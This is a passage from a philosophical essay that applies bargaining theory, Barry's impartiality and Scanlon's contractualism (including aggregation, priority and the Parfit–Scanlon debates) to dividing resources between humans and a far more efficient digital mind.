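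With these payoffs, and with both men playing as the disagreement point, Nash's solution gives Matthew 13 of every 14 evenings. Gauthier's would give him 7 of every 11, and Braithwaite's gives him 26 of every 43. All three give him more than half the evenings. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) describes a general pattern that fits this order, in which Nash's solution reacts more strongly to a bargaining advantage than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which is the same as Gauthier's when there are two parties.

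Braithwaite needed a way to compare the two men's payoffs, and Suppes (1958) describes his method in *Review of Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*. Each man has a cautious strategy, which secures the best result he can guarantee whatever the other does, and a counter-strategy, which holds the other man's payoff down as far as possible. Braithwaite assumed that each man would gain the same amount by switching from his cautious strategy to his counter-strategy while the other stayed cautious. This assumption gives a common unit, in which 17 evenings for Luke and 26 for Matthew give both men the same gain over playing at the same time. Suppes admired the attempt but pointed out that Braithwaite defended the unit almost entirely with geometry, which might not persuade the two men.

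The bargaining outcome also depends heavily on what happens if the talks fail. If failure meant silence instead of noise, Nash's solution would give Matthew 29 evenings in 42, or about 69 per cent instead of 93. His share would fall only because of a change in what each man stands to lose if they don't agree, since both would love music as much as before.

### What is wrong with threat advantage

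Matthew gets more evenings because he minds the noise less. That would help him in bargaining, but he can't easily offer it to Luke as a reason for having more. If Luke gradually got used to the noise, Nash's solution would give him more evenings, though he would have no more need to practise than before.

Barry objected, as Weale puts it, that justice as mutual advantage lets unequal starting positions carry over into the terms of agreement. The economist Vittorio Pelligra gives examples in a newspaper column, *Brian Barry and justice beyond blackmail*. A poor tenant rents a damp, run-down flat because the alternative is sleeping in a car. A struggling town accepts a polluting factory because it has no other prospects, while the company has dozens of other towns to choose from. Everyone who signs these deals gains by signing. On Barry's view, according to Pelligra, a theory that takes such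 starting points as given can describe how the world works but not how it should work.

A defender of bargaining might reply that the tenant is still better off with the flat, and Barry can agree. The tenant may be wise to sign and still have a complaint about the terms, just as H may be wise to take 5 units when the alternative is none. The size of H's fallback mainly affects what it is prudent for H to accept, rather than what it is fair to offer.

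*Morals by Agreement* does limit the starting point, using a condition Gauthier adapts from John Locke. A party may not bring to the bargain anything it gained by making others worse off than they would have been without that party. S could not count units it had stolen from H. But the condition helps H much less if S takes stars that H could never have reached, because H loses nothing. S's fallback could then be 90 units without any theft, and H would still get 5.

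Barry argued that the musicians should divide opportunities to play, not the satisfaction they get from playing, and called his solution "resourcist". In the simplest version, each man would start with a claim to half the evenings, and Matthew's tolerance for noise would not increase his claim.

In *Justice as Impartiality* each party still has a veto, but can't use it just to hold out for more. Weale identifies three kinds of terms in Barry's examples that a party may veto: those that leave it in absolute deprivation, those that leave it too far behind others, and those that stop governments from taxing people to pay for public goods. If H could not live on 5 units, it would have grounds to reject the 95–5 split even if it could not get more by force. A party's existing holdings can still matter under such a test. If H had built its whole life around the 10 units it already had, the harm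 of losing them would be a reason not to take them away, regardless of how well H could defend them.

### Parties with nothing to offer or threaten

The tenant can at least pay rent, so the landlord has some reason to make a deal. H is in a worse position in the last row of the first table. S can get all 100 units on its own, so no deal would make both sides better off, and H gets nothing however well it bargains.

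Barry thought this problem was particularly serious for later generations, who by definition have nothing to offer earlier ones. The same is true of most animals. It could also become true of ordinary humans if machines did every job better and cheaper and humans couldn't do any damage by refusing to cooperate. A supporter of mutual advantage could still hope that S would be generous, but H would have no complaint of injustice if S kept everything, because the theory recognises no duties of justice between parties that have nothing to gain from each other. Under reasonable rejection, H's reason to object to starving is equally strong whether or not H has the power to threaten S.

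Shulman and Bostrom raise a similar worry. They consider rules that give every agent's preferences equal weight, and note that parties with strong alternatives may not want to cooperate on those terms, since they get no more weight than parties with no power. Weighting agents by their bargaining power would solve this problem, but they think such weighting comes close to "might makes right". If S were decent enough to ask what it owed H, it could learn from a bargaining theory only that H was in no position to demand anything.

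### Gauthier's reply

Barry also argued that justice as mutual advantage undermines itself. Cross (2001) sets out the argument in *A Theory of Impartial Justice*. Barry thinks any theory of justice has to say what makes rules just, what motivates people to follow them, and how the two fit together. If just rules are those that serve everyone's interests, and people follow them only out of self-interest, each person will break the rules whenever they can get away with it. Barry considered repairing the theory by supposing that people want to act fairly. He thought this would fail too, because mutual advantage can produce plainly unfair arrangements, which people who care about fairness have no reason to support.

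Gauthier answered in Kelly's collection *Impartiality, Neutrality and Justice* (1998). He argued that people do best in the long run if others trust them, and that the surest way to seem trustworthy is to be trustworthy. This draws on his earlier idea of *constrained maximisation*. Suppose two people exchange promises. Each gets 2 if both keep their word and 1 if neither does, but someone who cheats an honest partner gets 3 and leaves the partner with 0. A constrained maximiser keeps promises only to other constrained maximisers. If everyone can see what kind of person they are dealing with, two constrained maximisers get 2 each, while a would-be cheat always gets 1 because nobody keeps promises to them. A constrained maximiser therefore never does worse than a would-be cheat, and does better when dealing with another constrained maximiser.

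The argument depends on people being able to recognise cheats, and critics doubt that they reliably can. Cross thinks it is an open question whether Barry or Gauthier is right about how people would behave, and finds such behaviour an odd basis for deciding what justice is. The second point seems right, since an unfair treaty could be stable.

Gauthier's reply also does not help the weakest parties. A constrained maximiser shows restraint only when they gain from everyone showing restraint. In the last row of the first table, S gains nothing from H's cooperation, so it has no reason of this kind to show H any restraint. S might want a good reputation with others, but it has made no promise to H that it could break.

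Barry thought it "an absurd demand" that a theory of justice should force people to behave justly whatever their beliefs or inclinations. To explain why the powerful should comply with fair terms, he relied on a desire he thought most people had, to live in a society whose members all freely accept its rules. Diemut Bubeck, another contributor to Kelly's collection, objects that this works only among people already in the habit of restraining and justifying their behaviour. An S without that habit might ignore Barry's terms, but Gauthier's terms would not restrain it either once it no longer needed H.

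Evolutionary models of bargaining give a more hopeful result. The philosopher Brian Skyrms studied a population whose members meet at random and each claim a third, a half or two-thirds of some good. Pairs whose claims add up to more than the whole get nothing, and strategies that do well become more common. From most starting points, everyone ends up claiming half, even though nobody in the model cares about fairness. But everyone in the model has the same fallback, which is nothing, so the result is much less reassuring when H meets an S that can take 90 units by itself.

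### Gaus and the comparison with no rule

Gaus's test doesn't mention bargaining, but it treats having no rule rather like a disagreement point. Suppose there are 100 units to divide, having no rule would leave H with 10 and S with 70, and both care only about their own shares. Any split that gives H between 10 and 30 units then passes, so the test doesn't settle whether H gets 11 or 29. If S could take everything without a rule, S would block any rule that gave H a share.

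Gaus allows more kinds of reasons than Gauthier does, including reasons from a person's own moral views, as long as other people can make sense of them. A kind S could therefore accept a rule that helped H, but H's share would then depend on whether S happened to be kind. Scanlon says Gauthier's test isn't interactive either, and that this is why both views lead to fairly minimal duties. His 2025 objection to Gaus, about respect for people whose needs others dismiss, therefore applies to Gauthier too.

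### Whether one idea of justice has to win

In *Rational, Fair, and Reasonable* (1996), Jonathan Wolff doubts that we must choose between mutual advantage and impartiality, as Barry does, and argues for keeping both along with a third idea, justice as reciprocity, which matches benefits to burdens. He recalls that in the 1980s the British were discussing schemes to give ordinary employees shares in their companies, while an American journalist used "reciprocity" for making people on welfare do community service. Both proposals appeal to the idea of matching benefits to burdens. Wolff also sees no reason why a theory of justice must explain people's motives, as Barry required. Cross replies on Barry's behalf that justice is supposed to take people beyond self-interest, and can do so only if it connects with something that motivates them.

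Wolff's pluralism is attractive when its three ideas support the same terms. A treaty on the stars might avoid a war, reward the people who built the probes and leave something for everyone else. But the ideas can conflict when a party has built nothing and can threaten nobody. Such a party has no claim under mutual advantage or reciprocity but may have a strong one under impartiality, and a pluralist still has to decide which idea takes priority.

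Albert Weale tried to combine mutual advantage and impartiality in one theory. In it, people make a social contract for mutual advantage, but they deliberate about its terms and have roughly equal bargaining power. *Democratic justice and contractarian injustice* (2017) replies that the two ideas are incompatible, and that deliberation requires material equality as well as equal power.

Barry was closer to Weale on this than his attack on Gauthier suggests. He recommended looking at real societies to see which came nearest to the "circumstances of impartiality", which include open debate and political groups that speak for every section of society. Weale credits him with the insight that democratic bargaining can produce just policies when power is widely dispersed and people respect reasoning. So it would be better to negotiate over space before any one party can take most of the stars alone.

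But bargaining differs from reasonable rejection even when the parties have equal power. If neither H nor S could get anything without a deal, Nash's solution would give them 50 units each, regardless of what they needed or could do with the units. Suppose H could live a full life on 5. S could then object that H's other 45 units would bring S 45,000 points of welfare and H only 45. H could ignore that objection when bargaining, but would have to answer it when looking for terms that nobody could reasonably reject.

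## One being who gains far more than anyone else

A ban on *aggregation*, or adding up different individuals' claims, can't answer S's objection to an equal split, because S is one individual with one very large complaint. (A crowd of beings who each gain a little raises a different problem.)

The ban also applies only between individuals, so if S's 50,000 points consisted of a million tiny pleasures, losing them would still be one individual's loss.

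### The larger loss and the worse position

The dispute is easiest to see with only two divisions to choose between:

| | H's welfare | S's welfare | Loss compared with the other division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 50 | 50,000 | S loses 50,000 |
| S takes everything | 0 | 100,000 | H loses 50 |

S has a much stronger complaint than H if we judge complaints by the size of the loss. But S would still have 50,000 points after its loss, while H would have nothing, so H has the stronger complaint if we judge by how badly off each would be.

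Comparing the sizes of the losses gives the same answer as utilitarianism here. When a choice between two divisions affects only two individuals, and each prefers a different division, the one preferred by the individual with more to lose always has the higher total. A ban on adding up claims can change the result only when at least three individuals are affected.

Scanlon's 1998 book seems to commit him to favoring S over H. Derek Parfit took from it what he called the *Greater Burden Claim*, which says that you can't reasonably reject a principle because it burdens you if every alternative would burden someone else much more. Every unit that goes to H brings H one point and deprives S of 1,000, so by this claim H can't reasonably reject a principle that leaves it with nothing. The word "much" gives H a little protection. If S got only 1.01 points from each unit, its burden would be barely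 larger than H's, so the claim wouldn't apply. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves out "much", so H would get nothing even in that case.

Parfit tested the claim with a case of organ donation, which Scanlon discusses in his 2025 paper. If Grey gave one of his organs to White, Grey would lose a few years of life and White would gain many more. Most people think this would be admirable but not required. Parfit argued that Scanlon's view does require it, because White would lose far more if Grey kept the organ than Grey would lose by giving it away. The same argument seems to apply to everything else a person controls, including money, property, time and energy. Scanlon calls the resulting rule the General Narrow Benefit Requirement. It would require people to give up any of these things whenever someone else would gain significantly more from them.

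H is in roughly Grey's position, except that Grey's organ is part of his body and the 100 units don't belong to anyone yet. The feeling that Grey may refuse probably comes partly from the organ being his, so Grey's case is better evidence about what people may keep than about how to divide unclaimed stars.

Scanlon rejects the requirement. He argues in part that the amount of something, such as years of life or hours of pain, is different from the strength of someone's reason to care about it. A larger amount often gives a stronger reason, but not always. If that is right, S's 50,000 points don't have to count as a complaint a thousand times as strong as H's.

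### Stronger complaints for the worse off

H could say that its complaint is stronger because it would be so much worse off. Scanlon accepted something like this in 1998, in a passage that Parfit quotes. Suppose one person is in a lot of pain and another in only a little, and we could relieve more of the second person's pain than of the first's. Scanlon thought the first person's worse situation strengthens her claim, even though she would get less relief. Parfit made this into the *Contractualist Priority View*, on which people have stronger grounds for rejecting a principle the worse off they are, and urged Scanlon to give the idea more weight. In 2025 Scanlon was inclined to agree that reasons to want more years of life, or relief from pain, may vary with how badly off a person would be without them.

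This helps H only if the extra strength is enough to make up for H's loss being a thousand times smaller than S's. Giving the worse off absolute priority would ensure that, but then H, rather than S, would get nearly all the resources, because H is so bad at turning them into welfare. The two would have equal welfare, at about 100 points each, when H had about 99.9 units and S had a tenth of a unit. Total welfare would drop to about 200 points, from 50,050 under an equal split.

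In *Should Losses Count?*, the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve uses a local council's choice to illustrate what is wrong with absolute priority. The council can improve a park where Bob walks his dog, or remove a wall that blocks a stunning sea view from Ann's house. Both are moderately well off. With the park, Ann has a welfare of 49 and Bob 52. With the view, Ann has 79 and Bob 48. Absolute priority favours the park because the worse-off person has 49 with the park and 48 with the view, although choosing the park leaves Ann 30 points lower and Bob four points higher.

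Philosophers have tried to capture Scanlon's more moderate position with the *Complaint Model*, on which a person's complaint grows with what they lose and with how badly off they would be. Voorhoeve suggests combining the two by converting each welfare level into a moral value, which rises more and more slowly as welfare increases, and measuring complaints as losses of moral value. His example uses square roots. Ann's complaint against the park is then 1.9 and Bob's against the view is 0.3, so Ann wins. If Bob were very badly off, with 4 points instead of 52 under the park and 0 instead of 48 under the view, his complaint would be 2 and he would narrowly win.

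Square roots aren't enough to save H. Its complaint against S taking everything is √50, or about 7, while S's complaint against an equal split is √100,000 − √50,000, or about 93. A more steeply flattening curve does give H the win:

| How welfare becomes moral value | H's complaint | S's complaint | Larger complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50 | 50,000 | S |
| Square root | 7.1 | 92.6 | S |
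| Fifth root | 2.2 | 1.3 | H |
| Logarithm (of welfare plus one) | 3.9 | 0.7 | H |

The fifth root doesn't always protect H either, because S would win if it were a million times as efficient as H instead of a thousand. With the logarithm, H wins however efficient S becomes, since halving S's welfare always lowers its logarithm by about 0.7. But if the only reason to use a logarithm is that it protects H, the curve merely restates the judgment that H should win. Scanlon would probably not look for a curve, because he doubts that people have any clear idea of how strong a reason is apart from judging whether it is sufficient in a particular situation. They would have to judge directly whether H's destitution is a good enough reason for S to forgo 50,000 points.

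Scanlon's 1982 essay in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams 1982) doesn't settle the matter. H can appeal to how bad H's position would be, and S can appeal to how much S would have to give up to improve it.

Voorhoeve doubts that losses of this kind should count at all, though he leaves open that someone may find a better way to count them. He imagines 900 patients spread around the coast of an island, who all get steadily worse until treatment reaches them along a one-way road. One route reaches them in order on days 1 to 900. The other reaches the last patient on day 2 and everyone else on days 3 to 901. The last patient would lose 898 days under the first route, while nobody else would lose more than two under the second, so the Complaint Model favours the second. But every place in the queue is then worse, because treatment comes a day later. Voorhoeve therefore rejects the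 model. He believes that nobody has a claim to be moved to the front if this makes some place in the queue worse and none better. The philosopher Michael Otsuka argues that it matters whether someone is worse off than they could have been, though he thinks it also matters how good a distribution is regardless of who gets which place.

If losses don't count, S can't complain just because it could have had 100,000 points. This helps H less than it seems to, because someone still has to weigh the two positions. In the island case one route is worse at every position, but here the lower position is better under an equal split (50 instead of 0) and the higher one is better if S takes everything. Adding the square roots of the points gives about 231 for an equal split and 316 for S taking everything, so H loses by that method too.

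### Urgent needs and large gains

H could also argue that welfare is the wrong thing to compare. In *Preference and urgency*, Scanlon (1975) distinguishes subjective standards, which compare people's claims using only their own preferences, from objective ones. He argues that subjective standards give badly counterintuitive results. In his best-known example, a man would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Scanlon grants that the man may have some claim to help with the monument, but thinks it is weaker than a claim to help with getting enough to eat, even though the monument may matter more to him than food.

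Similar reasoning would favour H in the division of 100 units. Suppose again that H could live a full life on 5 units but would starve without them, which is about as urgent as a need can be. With 95 units instead of 100, S would have 95,000 points instead of 100,000 and might miss only some refinements to an already magnificent life. H's claim would be stronger even if S cared about those refinements more intensely than H cares about eating.

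But the monument example is about how much people *want* things, whereas S's points measure how well its life goes, so Scanlon needs a further step to deal with S. He partly supplied it in the 1982 essay, where he wrote that others don't have to recognise every interest that it is rational for someone to have. Which interests they must recognise depends on moral argument. In a Tanner lecture on well-being, Scanlon also describes a common assumption that a single notion of well-being guides people's own choices, guides what their friends and parents should promote for them, and determines how their interests count in moral argument. If different notions can fill these roles, S would be right to use its 1,000 points per unit when making its own plans, but other people could still decline to give its claim a thousand times the weight of H's.

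The journalist Matt Bruenig (2013), in *TM Scanlon is wrong about in-kind benefits and you might be too*, objects to using the monument example against cash benefits. He says that benefits are income belonging to the people who receive them, so calling them aid gives others no right to control how they are spent. He adds that anyone who thinks such spending is bad should ban it for rich and poor alike. Unclaimed stars aren't aid either, since they have no owner who could give them away. On Bruenig's reasoning, a star's owner wouldn't have to show that it was for something urgent. But this doesn't help S much, because if what people do with their shares is their own business, S can hardly ask for a larger share on the grounds that it would benefit so much from it.

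A more serious problem is who draws up the list of urgent needs. Humans would naturally start with food, shelter and health, and might leave out something just as vital to a being like S, so H could be accused of choosing a standard that favours its own claim. According to the abstract of Scanlon's 1975 article, the reasons for using objective standards "seem inconclusive and possibly circular".

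Urgency also protects H only up to a point. Once H has its 5 units, its claim to a sixth may be no more urgent than S's, and S would gain far more from it. S might have urgent needs too. If its 50,000 points came from relieving agony instead of refinements, an objective standard would give them great weight.

### The wish for secure holdings

Scanlon's main reply to the case of Grey and White is about security. He says Parfit considers only what a single transplant would do, but a principle also affects people who never take part in a transplant. If anyone who would benefit more could demand your organs, you could never count on keeping them. Everyone has some reason to want the power to demand organs and some reason to want protection from such demands. Scanlon judges the protection more important, though he allows that others may disagree.

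H likewise couldn't plan its life if S could demand its energy or territory at any time. The points don't capture this reason well, because it is about control over one's life. Scanlon considers the worry that such reasons are selfish, as when someone treats their own deepest projects as overriding every duty to others. He answers that security must count on both sides, and that people also want to be able to rely on help. This gives S little support under an equal split, since a being with 50,000 points doesn't need rescuing.

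Daniel Koltonski argues in *But I've Got My Own Life to Live* that an affluent person's entitlement to live their own life doesn't reduce the very demanding duty of aid that Peter Singer defends. It means instead that the affluent person is also wronged by a world with so much desperate need, because the duty takes over their life. By analogy, H might have a genuine grievance about having to serve S and still have to do it. But Koltonski is writing about desperate need, so his argument has much less force when S merely wants to go from 50,000 points to 100,000.

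The bigger difficulty for H is that security mostly protects what one already has. If S got all 100 units at the start and could keep them for good, both would be perfectly secure in what they had, but H would have nothing. H needs to argue that it has reason to want a secure *share*, because it can't control its life without any resources. This argument is plausible for the units H needs to live on, but weaker for the fiftieth unit.

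### A rule that undermines itself

Scanlon also points out that White would gain less than it first appears from a right to Grey's organ. If people must give up organs to whoever would benefit most, White can keep his new one only until somebody else would benefit from it even more, so he loses his reason for wanting the rule.

Scanlon compares White's mistake to Kant's example of a man who wants it to be permissible to borrow money on a false promise to repay. If everyone knew that such promises were permissible, nobody would lend to him. Kant saw this as a contradiction. Scanlon thinks that pointing out the contradiction isn't enough, and that one still has to ask how much reason people have to want the rule, given its effect on their own gains.

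Suppose S expects to live for 1,000 years and gets 1,000 points a year from each unit it holds, but each year there is a one in ten chance that a more efficient being will appear and take everything. Under a rule that always gives resources to the most efficient being, S would hold all 100 units for about ten years on average and get a total of a million points. If it could instead keep 50 units for life, it would get 50 million, so it would be better off rejecting the rule, even though the rule seemed to favour it.

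But S can easily avoid this by proposing that each unit go once, and permanently, to whoever would gain most from it at the time. Later arrivals would then get nothing that S already holds. A single division of the stars at the start of settlement would work this way.

Some resources are gone once someone uses them. Scanlon says his argument doesn't apply to pulling a drowning person out of a pond, because a rule requiring rescue doesn't make being rescued any less valuable. Burning energy is similar, because a more efficient being might take a star from S but can't take back the energy S used last year. The self-undermining argument therefore works better for territory and other lasting assets than for energy that S uses at once.

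### If humans can only ever give

The security and self-undermining arguments fit Grey and White well because either man might one day need an organ. Scanlon stresses that every individual is both a potential benefactor and a potential beneficiary, and so has reasons on both sides. He doesn't discuss a world where some individuals could only be benefactors. Humans might be in that position if every digital mind got more from resources than any human could.

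H's reasons for rejecting the rule would then be stronger than Grey's. Grey would at least get a kind of insurance in return for the risk of losing an organ, while H would run the risk and get no insurance, because it would never be the one who gains most.

If S could be certain of always being the most efficient, it would never have to pass anything on, so the rule wouldn't undermine what it gained and the self-undermining argument would fail completely. But over millions of years somebody would probably build a more efficient being, unless S was already as efficient as physics allows or could prevent others from building one. S might still reject the rule simply because it couldn't rule out being overtaken.

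The argument from security still applies, but it is weaker. H can no longer tell S that S would want the same protection for itself, only that the protection matters to H. A contractualist has to take that seriously, because a personal reason counts even when nobody else shares it. But S's 50,000 points also give S a personal reason, and the contractualist still has to decide which reason is sufficient. Scanlon's appeal to what a single person would want from both positions doesn't help here, because nobody could occupy both.

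H might object to the one-sidedness itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a lawn that will survive as long as 90 per cent of people keep off it. Members of a racial majority could object that a rule letting only a privileged minority walk there is disrespectful, even if they would rather nobody walked on it. H could make a similar complaint about a rule that reserved the stars for digital minds as such. The complaint is weaker against a rule that refers only to efficiency because, unlike race, how much someone would gain from a resource is at least relevant to who should have it.

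### A day for H or a year for S

In the original example, H can always point out that S has plenty. Suppose instead that both are about to die and one indivisible unit of energy is left, which nobody owns. It would keep H alive for another day or S for another year, and a day of life is worth the same to each of them.

H is no longer worse off than S, so priority to the worse off doesn't help H. Both start from the same point, so S would have the larger complaint in Voorhoeve's model however quickly the curve flattens. (H might do better if we counted whole lives, as Parfit does in his examples about a patient called Jack, and S had already lived for 10,000 years.) Both need the energy to survive, so neither need is more urgent in kind, and Scanlon accepts that people have more reason to want five extra years than five extra days. Security doesn't favour H either, because the unit of energy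 isn't H's. If it were in H's own battery, H would be much more like Grey and could have good reason to keep it. S will also burn the energy, so a more efficient being couldn't take it away later.

S therefore seems to have the stronger claim, and it is hard to see this as monstrous. If a hospital had one dose of a medicine that would give one patient a day and another a year, most people would give it to the second. Choosing H over S would mean treating a year of S's life as less important than a day of H's. H might ask for a coin toss, which Frances Kamm defends for cases where two people will each die without help and only one can be saved. But her argument, which Voorhoeve discusses, depends on the two claims being equal, and a claim to a day doesn't look equal to a claim to a year.

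The answer is less clear if a second unit turns up an hour later. S now has a year's supply, and H still has only hours to live. S would again gain 365 times as much as H, or 7.9 times as much if we measure benefit by the square root of total days. But H will die today without the unit, while S has a year to look for another source of energy. That seems a good reason to give this one to H. If both knew for certain that there was no more energy to find, H would no longer have that reason and would be asking S to give up a year of life so that H could have a day.

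## Whether many smaller claims can outweigh a few large ones

A ban on adding up claims made no difference in the comparison between H and S because there was only one of each. It matters a great deal when one side has many people, and the stars could support trillions.

### Jones and the football match

Scanlon's best-known argument against adding up claims comes from his 1998 book. Jones is in severe pain after an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. Someone could free him at once, but only by interrupting the broadcast of a football match that very many people are enjoying. Otherwise he has to wait an hour. Suikkanen (2004), in *What We Owe to Many*, retells the story with electric shocks, a World Cup final and billions of viewers.

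Almost everyone thinks Jones should get help now. A utilitarian can't be sure of that without knowing how many people are watching. If his hour of pain is as bad as the disappointment of 100,000 viewers, then with 100,001 viewers a utilitarian would let the match go on. Scanlon answered that no viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as Jones's, and that the viewers' combined disappointment isn't a complaint at all, because no one person feels all of it.

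Parfit calls the rule behind this answer the *Individualist Restriction*. Under it, a person may reject a principle only by appealing to what it would mean for themselves or for other individuals, taken one at a time. In its simplest form, the restriction leads to *pairwise comparison*, which compares the strongest individual complaint on each side and ignores how many people share it. In 1998, Scanlon softened this by letting numbers break a tie between equal burdens and also count when one burden was not much smaller than another.

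### One drowning stranger or two

Suppose A is alone in one sinking boat, B and C are in another, and a rescuer has time to reach only one boat. Most people think the rescuer must go to B and C. But A, B and C each stand to lose a life, so pairwise comparison gives a tie. The philosopher John Taurek accepted the tie in 1977 and recommended tossing a coin. According to Otsuka (2000), in *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one*, Taurek reasoned that equal concern for all three means giving each an equal chance, and that a rule of always saving more people gives A no chance.

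Scanlon wanted to avoid a coin toss without adding B's claim to C's. He argued that if only A and B were in danger, the rescuer could save either one. If C is in danger along with B and the rescuer may still go either way, C can complain that the rescuer is deciding as if C didn't exist. C's life matters as much as anyone's, so C's presence should break the tie in favor of saving B and C.

Otsuka objected that C's claim tips the balance only in combination with B's, since by itself it merely ties with A's. The argument therefore seems to rely on the claim of a group, which Scanlon had ruled out. Brooks (2002), in *Saving the Greatest Number*, agrees, but Suikkanen thinks that A's and B's claims neutralise each other, that C's claim alone then decides the matter, and that B is simply lucky to share C's boat. He considers the coin toss a more serious problem, because it replaces somebody's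 certain death with an even chance for everyone, which weakens the strongest complaint.

Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, raises two more objections to the tie-break. A weighted lottery that gave A a one-in-three chance of rescue, and B and C's boat a two-in-three chance, would also let C's presence make a difference. And C's complaint would be no stronger if the boat held a billion people instead of two, although leaving a billion people to drown seems a much greater wrong.

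Pairwise comparison is also hard to defend when burdens are nearly equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a choice between one person suffering 100 years of agony and a million people each suffering 100 years minus a day. Because an extra day of agony is a serious burden, strict pairwise comparison spares the one person and lets the million suffer.

Pairwise comparison can even fail to produce an answer. In *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number*, Otsuka imagines four people who have lost the use of all their limbs, and three pills to divide among them. One pill would restore both arms to any of the first three people, and more pills would do them no further good. The fourth person would regain one limb per pill. Moving a pill from the fourth person to one of the others who has none restores two limbs at the expense of one, so the division seems to end with one pill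 for each of the three. But if the fourth person got all three pills instead, they would regain three limbs, while nobody else would lose more than two. Pairwise comparison therefore favours giving the fourth person all the pills, and then favours moving them back to the others one at a time. Using this method to divide star systems could lead to the same cycle.

### Jack and a million others

Parfit argued against the Individualist Restriction at a 2016 symposium in Bern, in a talk published in 2021. He asked his audience to imagine being doctors whose patients, Jack and some others, are all 25 and have conditions that will shorten their lives.

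| | Jack lives to | Each of the others lives to |
|---|---|---|
| **Case One:** treat nobody | 30 | 70 |
| Treat Jack | 70 | 70 |
| Treat the others | 30 | 75 |
| **Case Two:** treat nobody | 30 | 30 |
| Treat Jack alone | 70 | 30 |
| Treat everyone | 35 | 35 |

In Case One, Jack gets his 40 years under pairwise comparison, however many other people could have had five more. Parfit thought this too extreme for very large numbers but fairly plausible for eight, twelve or twenty. In those smaller cases, he thought Jack should come first because he would otherwise die at 30 while the others live to 70, rather than because his benefit is eight times as large as theirs, which is the basis for pairwise comparison.

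Case Two removes that difference, since without treatment everyone dies at 30. Jack would live 35 years longer if the doctors treated only him, while each of the others would live five years longer if they treated everyone. Pairwise comparison still favours Jack, even against a million others who would together gain five million years. Parfit calls this "clearly false". He would treat everyone even if there were only seven others, when both options add 40 years in total, because the years would be shared more fairly. For the same reason, he might treat everyone even if there were six or fewer.

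He concluded that Scanlon had misdiagnosed what is wrong with utilitarianism. In his view, utilitarians are right to count numbers but wrong to think it doesn't matter how benefits are distributed. He wanted each of the other patients to be able to object on behalf of the whole group.

Keeping pairwise comparison but giving more weight to the worse off doesn't help Scanlon much in Case Two. Even with the logarithmic weighting of lifespan that favoured saving H in the one-against-one case, Jack's complaint is about 0.7 and each of the others' is only 0.15. The weighting would have to be far steeper for someone who dies at 30 instead of 35 to have a stronger complaint than Jack, who dies at 35 instead of 70.

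### One being against all of humanity

A super-beneficiary, S, could be in Jack's position. Suppose that S and eight billion humans will all die soon, and that a year of life is worth the same to each of them. The energy of one unclaimed star could give either S another 100 years or every human another 50. A utilitarian would give the star to the humans, because together they would gain 400 billion years. Pairwise comparison favors S, because S would gain 100 years and each human would gain only 50.

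This makes S a worse monster than Nozick's utility monster, which had to gain more than all its victims lost together. S only has to gain more than any one of its victims loses. Like H, humans can still appeal to urgency or to how badly off each of them would be, but the fact that there are eight billion of them doesn't strengthen their case.

A forum post, *Partial Aggregation's Utility Monster*, takes this further with a being that lives for an immensely long time and has slightly blurry vision for a few minutes each morning. A doctor can either cure its eyes permanently or spare someone else days of torture. If the harm of the blurry mornings adds up within the being's life, then over, say, a trillion years it might outweigh the torture. If, as the post then assumes, a claim 100 times as strong as another beats any number of the weaker claims, a being that lived for 100 trillion years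 would get the cure even if infinitely many people faced the torture.

The argument assumes that tiny harms to one person can always add up to an enormous complaint. Scanlon doesn't have to accept that, since he doesn't measure reasons by amounts alone. Perhaps no number of blurry mornings gives anyone as strong a reason to object as torture does. The same reply would weaken S's complaint if its points came from a very long series of trivial pleasures, but not if they came from things that plainly matter, such as decades of life.

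### Scanlon's change of view

In 2025 Scanlon gave up what he calls the "strictly bilateral" reading of his test, on which a person who rejects a principle has to answer only the strongest opposing reason. He had thought the problem with how this reading handles numbers was that it clashed with common sense. He now thinks the problem is deeper, because nobody can justify a principle to everyone affected while ignoring most of their reasons. He also accepts Otsuka's point that neither B nor C alone has sufficient reason to reject a principle that lets the rescuer save A. C's complaint of making no difference is a good criticism of pairwise comparison, though it isn't another personal reason of C's.

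He still holds that only an individual's personal reasons can be grounds for rejecting a principle, but he adds that a single person's reasons can combine, even when they concern other people. For example, a father is deciding whether to stay at work and revise a paper. His wife would like help with a project, and his daughter would like him to listen to her music practice. Neither reason alone may be enough to justify going home, but the two together may be.

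Suppose that A wants to reject a principle that lets the rescuer go to B and C. A has to consider what rejecting it would do to B and to C. A's and B's reasons to want rescue are equally strong, so they *counterbalance* each other (Scanlon adapts the idea from Frances Kamm and Rahul Kumar). A has nothing left to set against C's reason, so it would be unreasonable for A to reject the principle. A adds up the reasons in deliberating, so the argument doesn't need to posit a group that suffers two deaths.

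This shows that the rescuer may save the larger group, but not that the rescuer must, which is harder to show. In Scanlon's example, A, B and C are on one rock and W, X, Y and Z are on another. W wants to reject a principle that lets the rescuer choose the smaller group. The reasons of A, B and C all count against rejecting it, but W can't use the reasons X, Y and Z have for rejecting it, because those aren't W's personal reasons. So reasons against rejecting a principle add up while reasons for rejecting it don't, which seems to leave W with one reason against three, even though W is in the larger group.

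Scanlon's solution is that W's rejection would also save X, Y and Z, which makes it less harmful. Their three reasons balance those of A, B and C, and W's own reason is then enough to justify the rejection. X, Y and Z can each argue in the same way. If the rescuer goes to the smaller group, he wrongs each of the four people on the other rock. Scanlon admits that this may look like a roundabout way to reach an obvious conclusion.

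Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, argues that this sort of balancing assumes both the equality of persons and what social choice theorists call positive responsiveness, which is roughly the principle that extra support for one of two tied options breaks the tie. Taurek could agree that every life matters equally and still deny that one more life breaks the tie.

The asymmetry probably does little to protect small groups from large ones. Suppose that ten cases of paraplegia counterbalance one death, and that a rescuer can save either one person from death or eleven from paraplegia. The eleven can't object as a group, but any one of them can point out that the other ten counterbalance the death. That person's own reason is then unopposed, so the larger group wins. Scanlon doesn't work through a case like this, but the result seems to follow if his argument about equal burdens carries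 over to unequal ones.

### Which reasons are relevant

By the same reasoning, a large enough audience could outweigh Jones. To avoid this conclusion, Scanlon says reasons add up only if they are *relevant* to the decision. When he mentioned relevance in 1998, it was a matter of whether one harm was serious enough to weigh against another. He now thinks it also depends on what is being decided and on the relationships between the people involved. The father's reasons to go home, for example, depend on whose wishes are involved.

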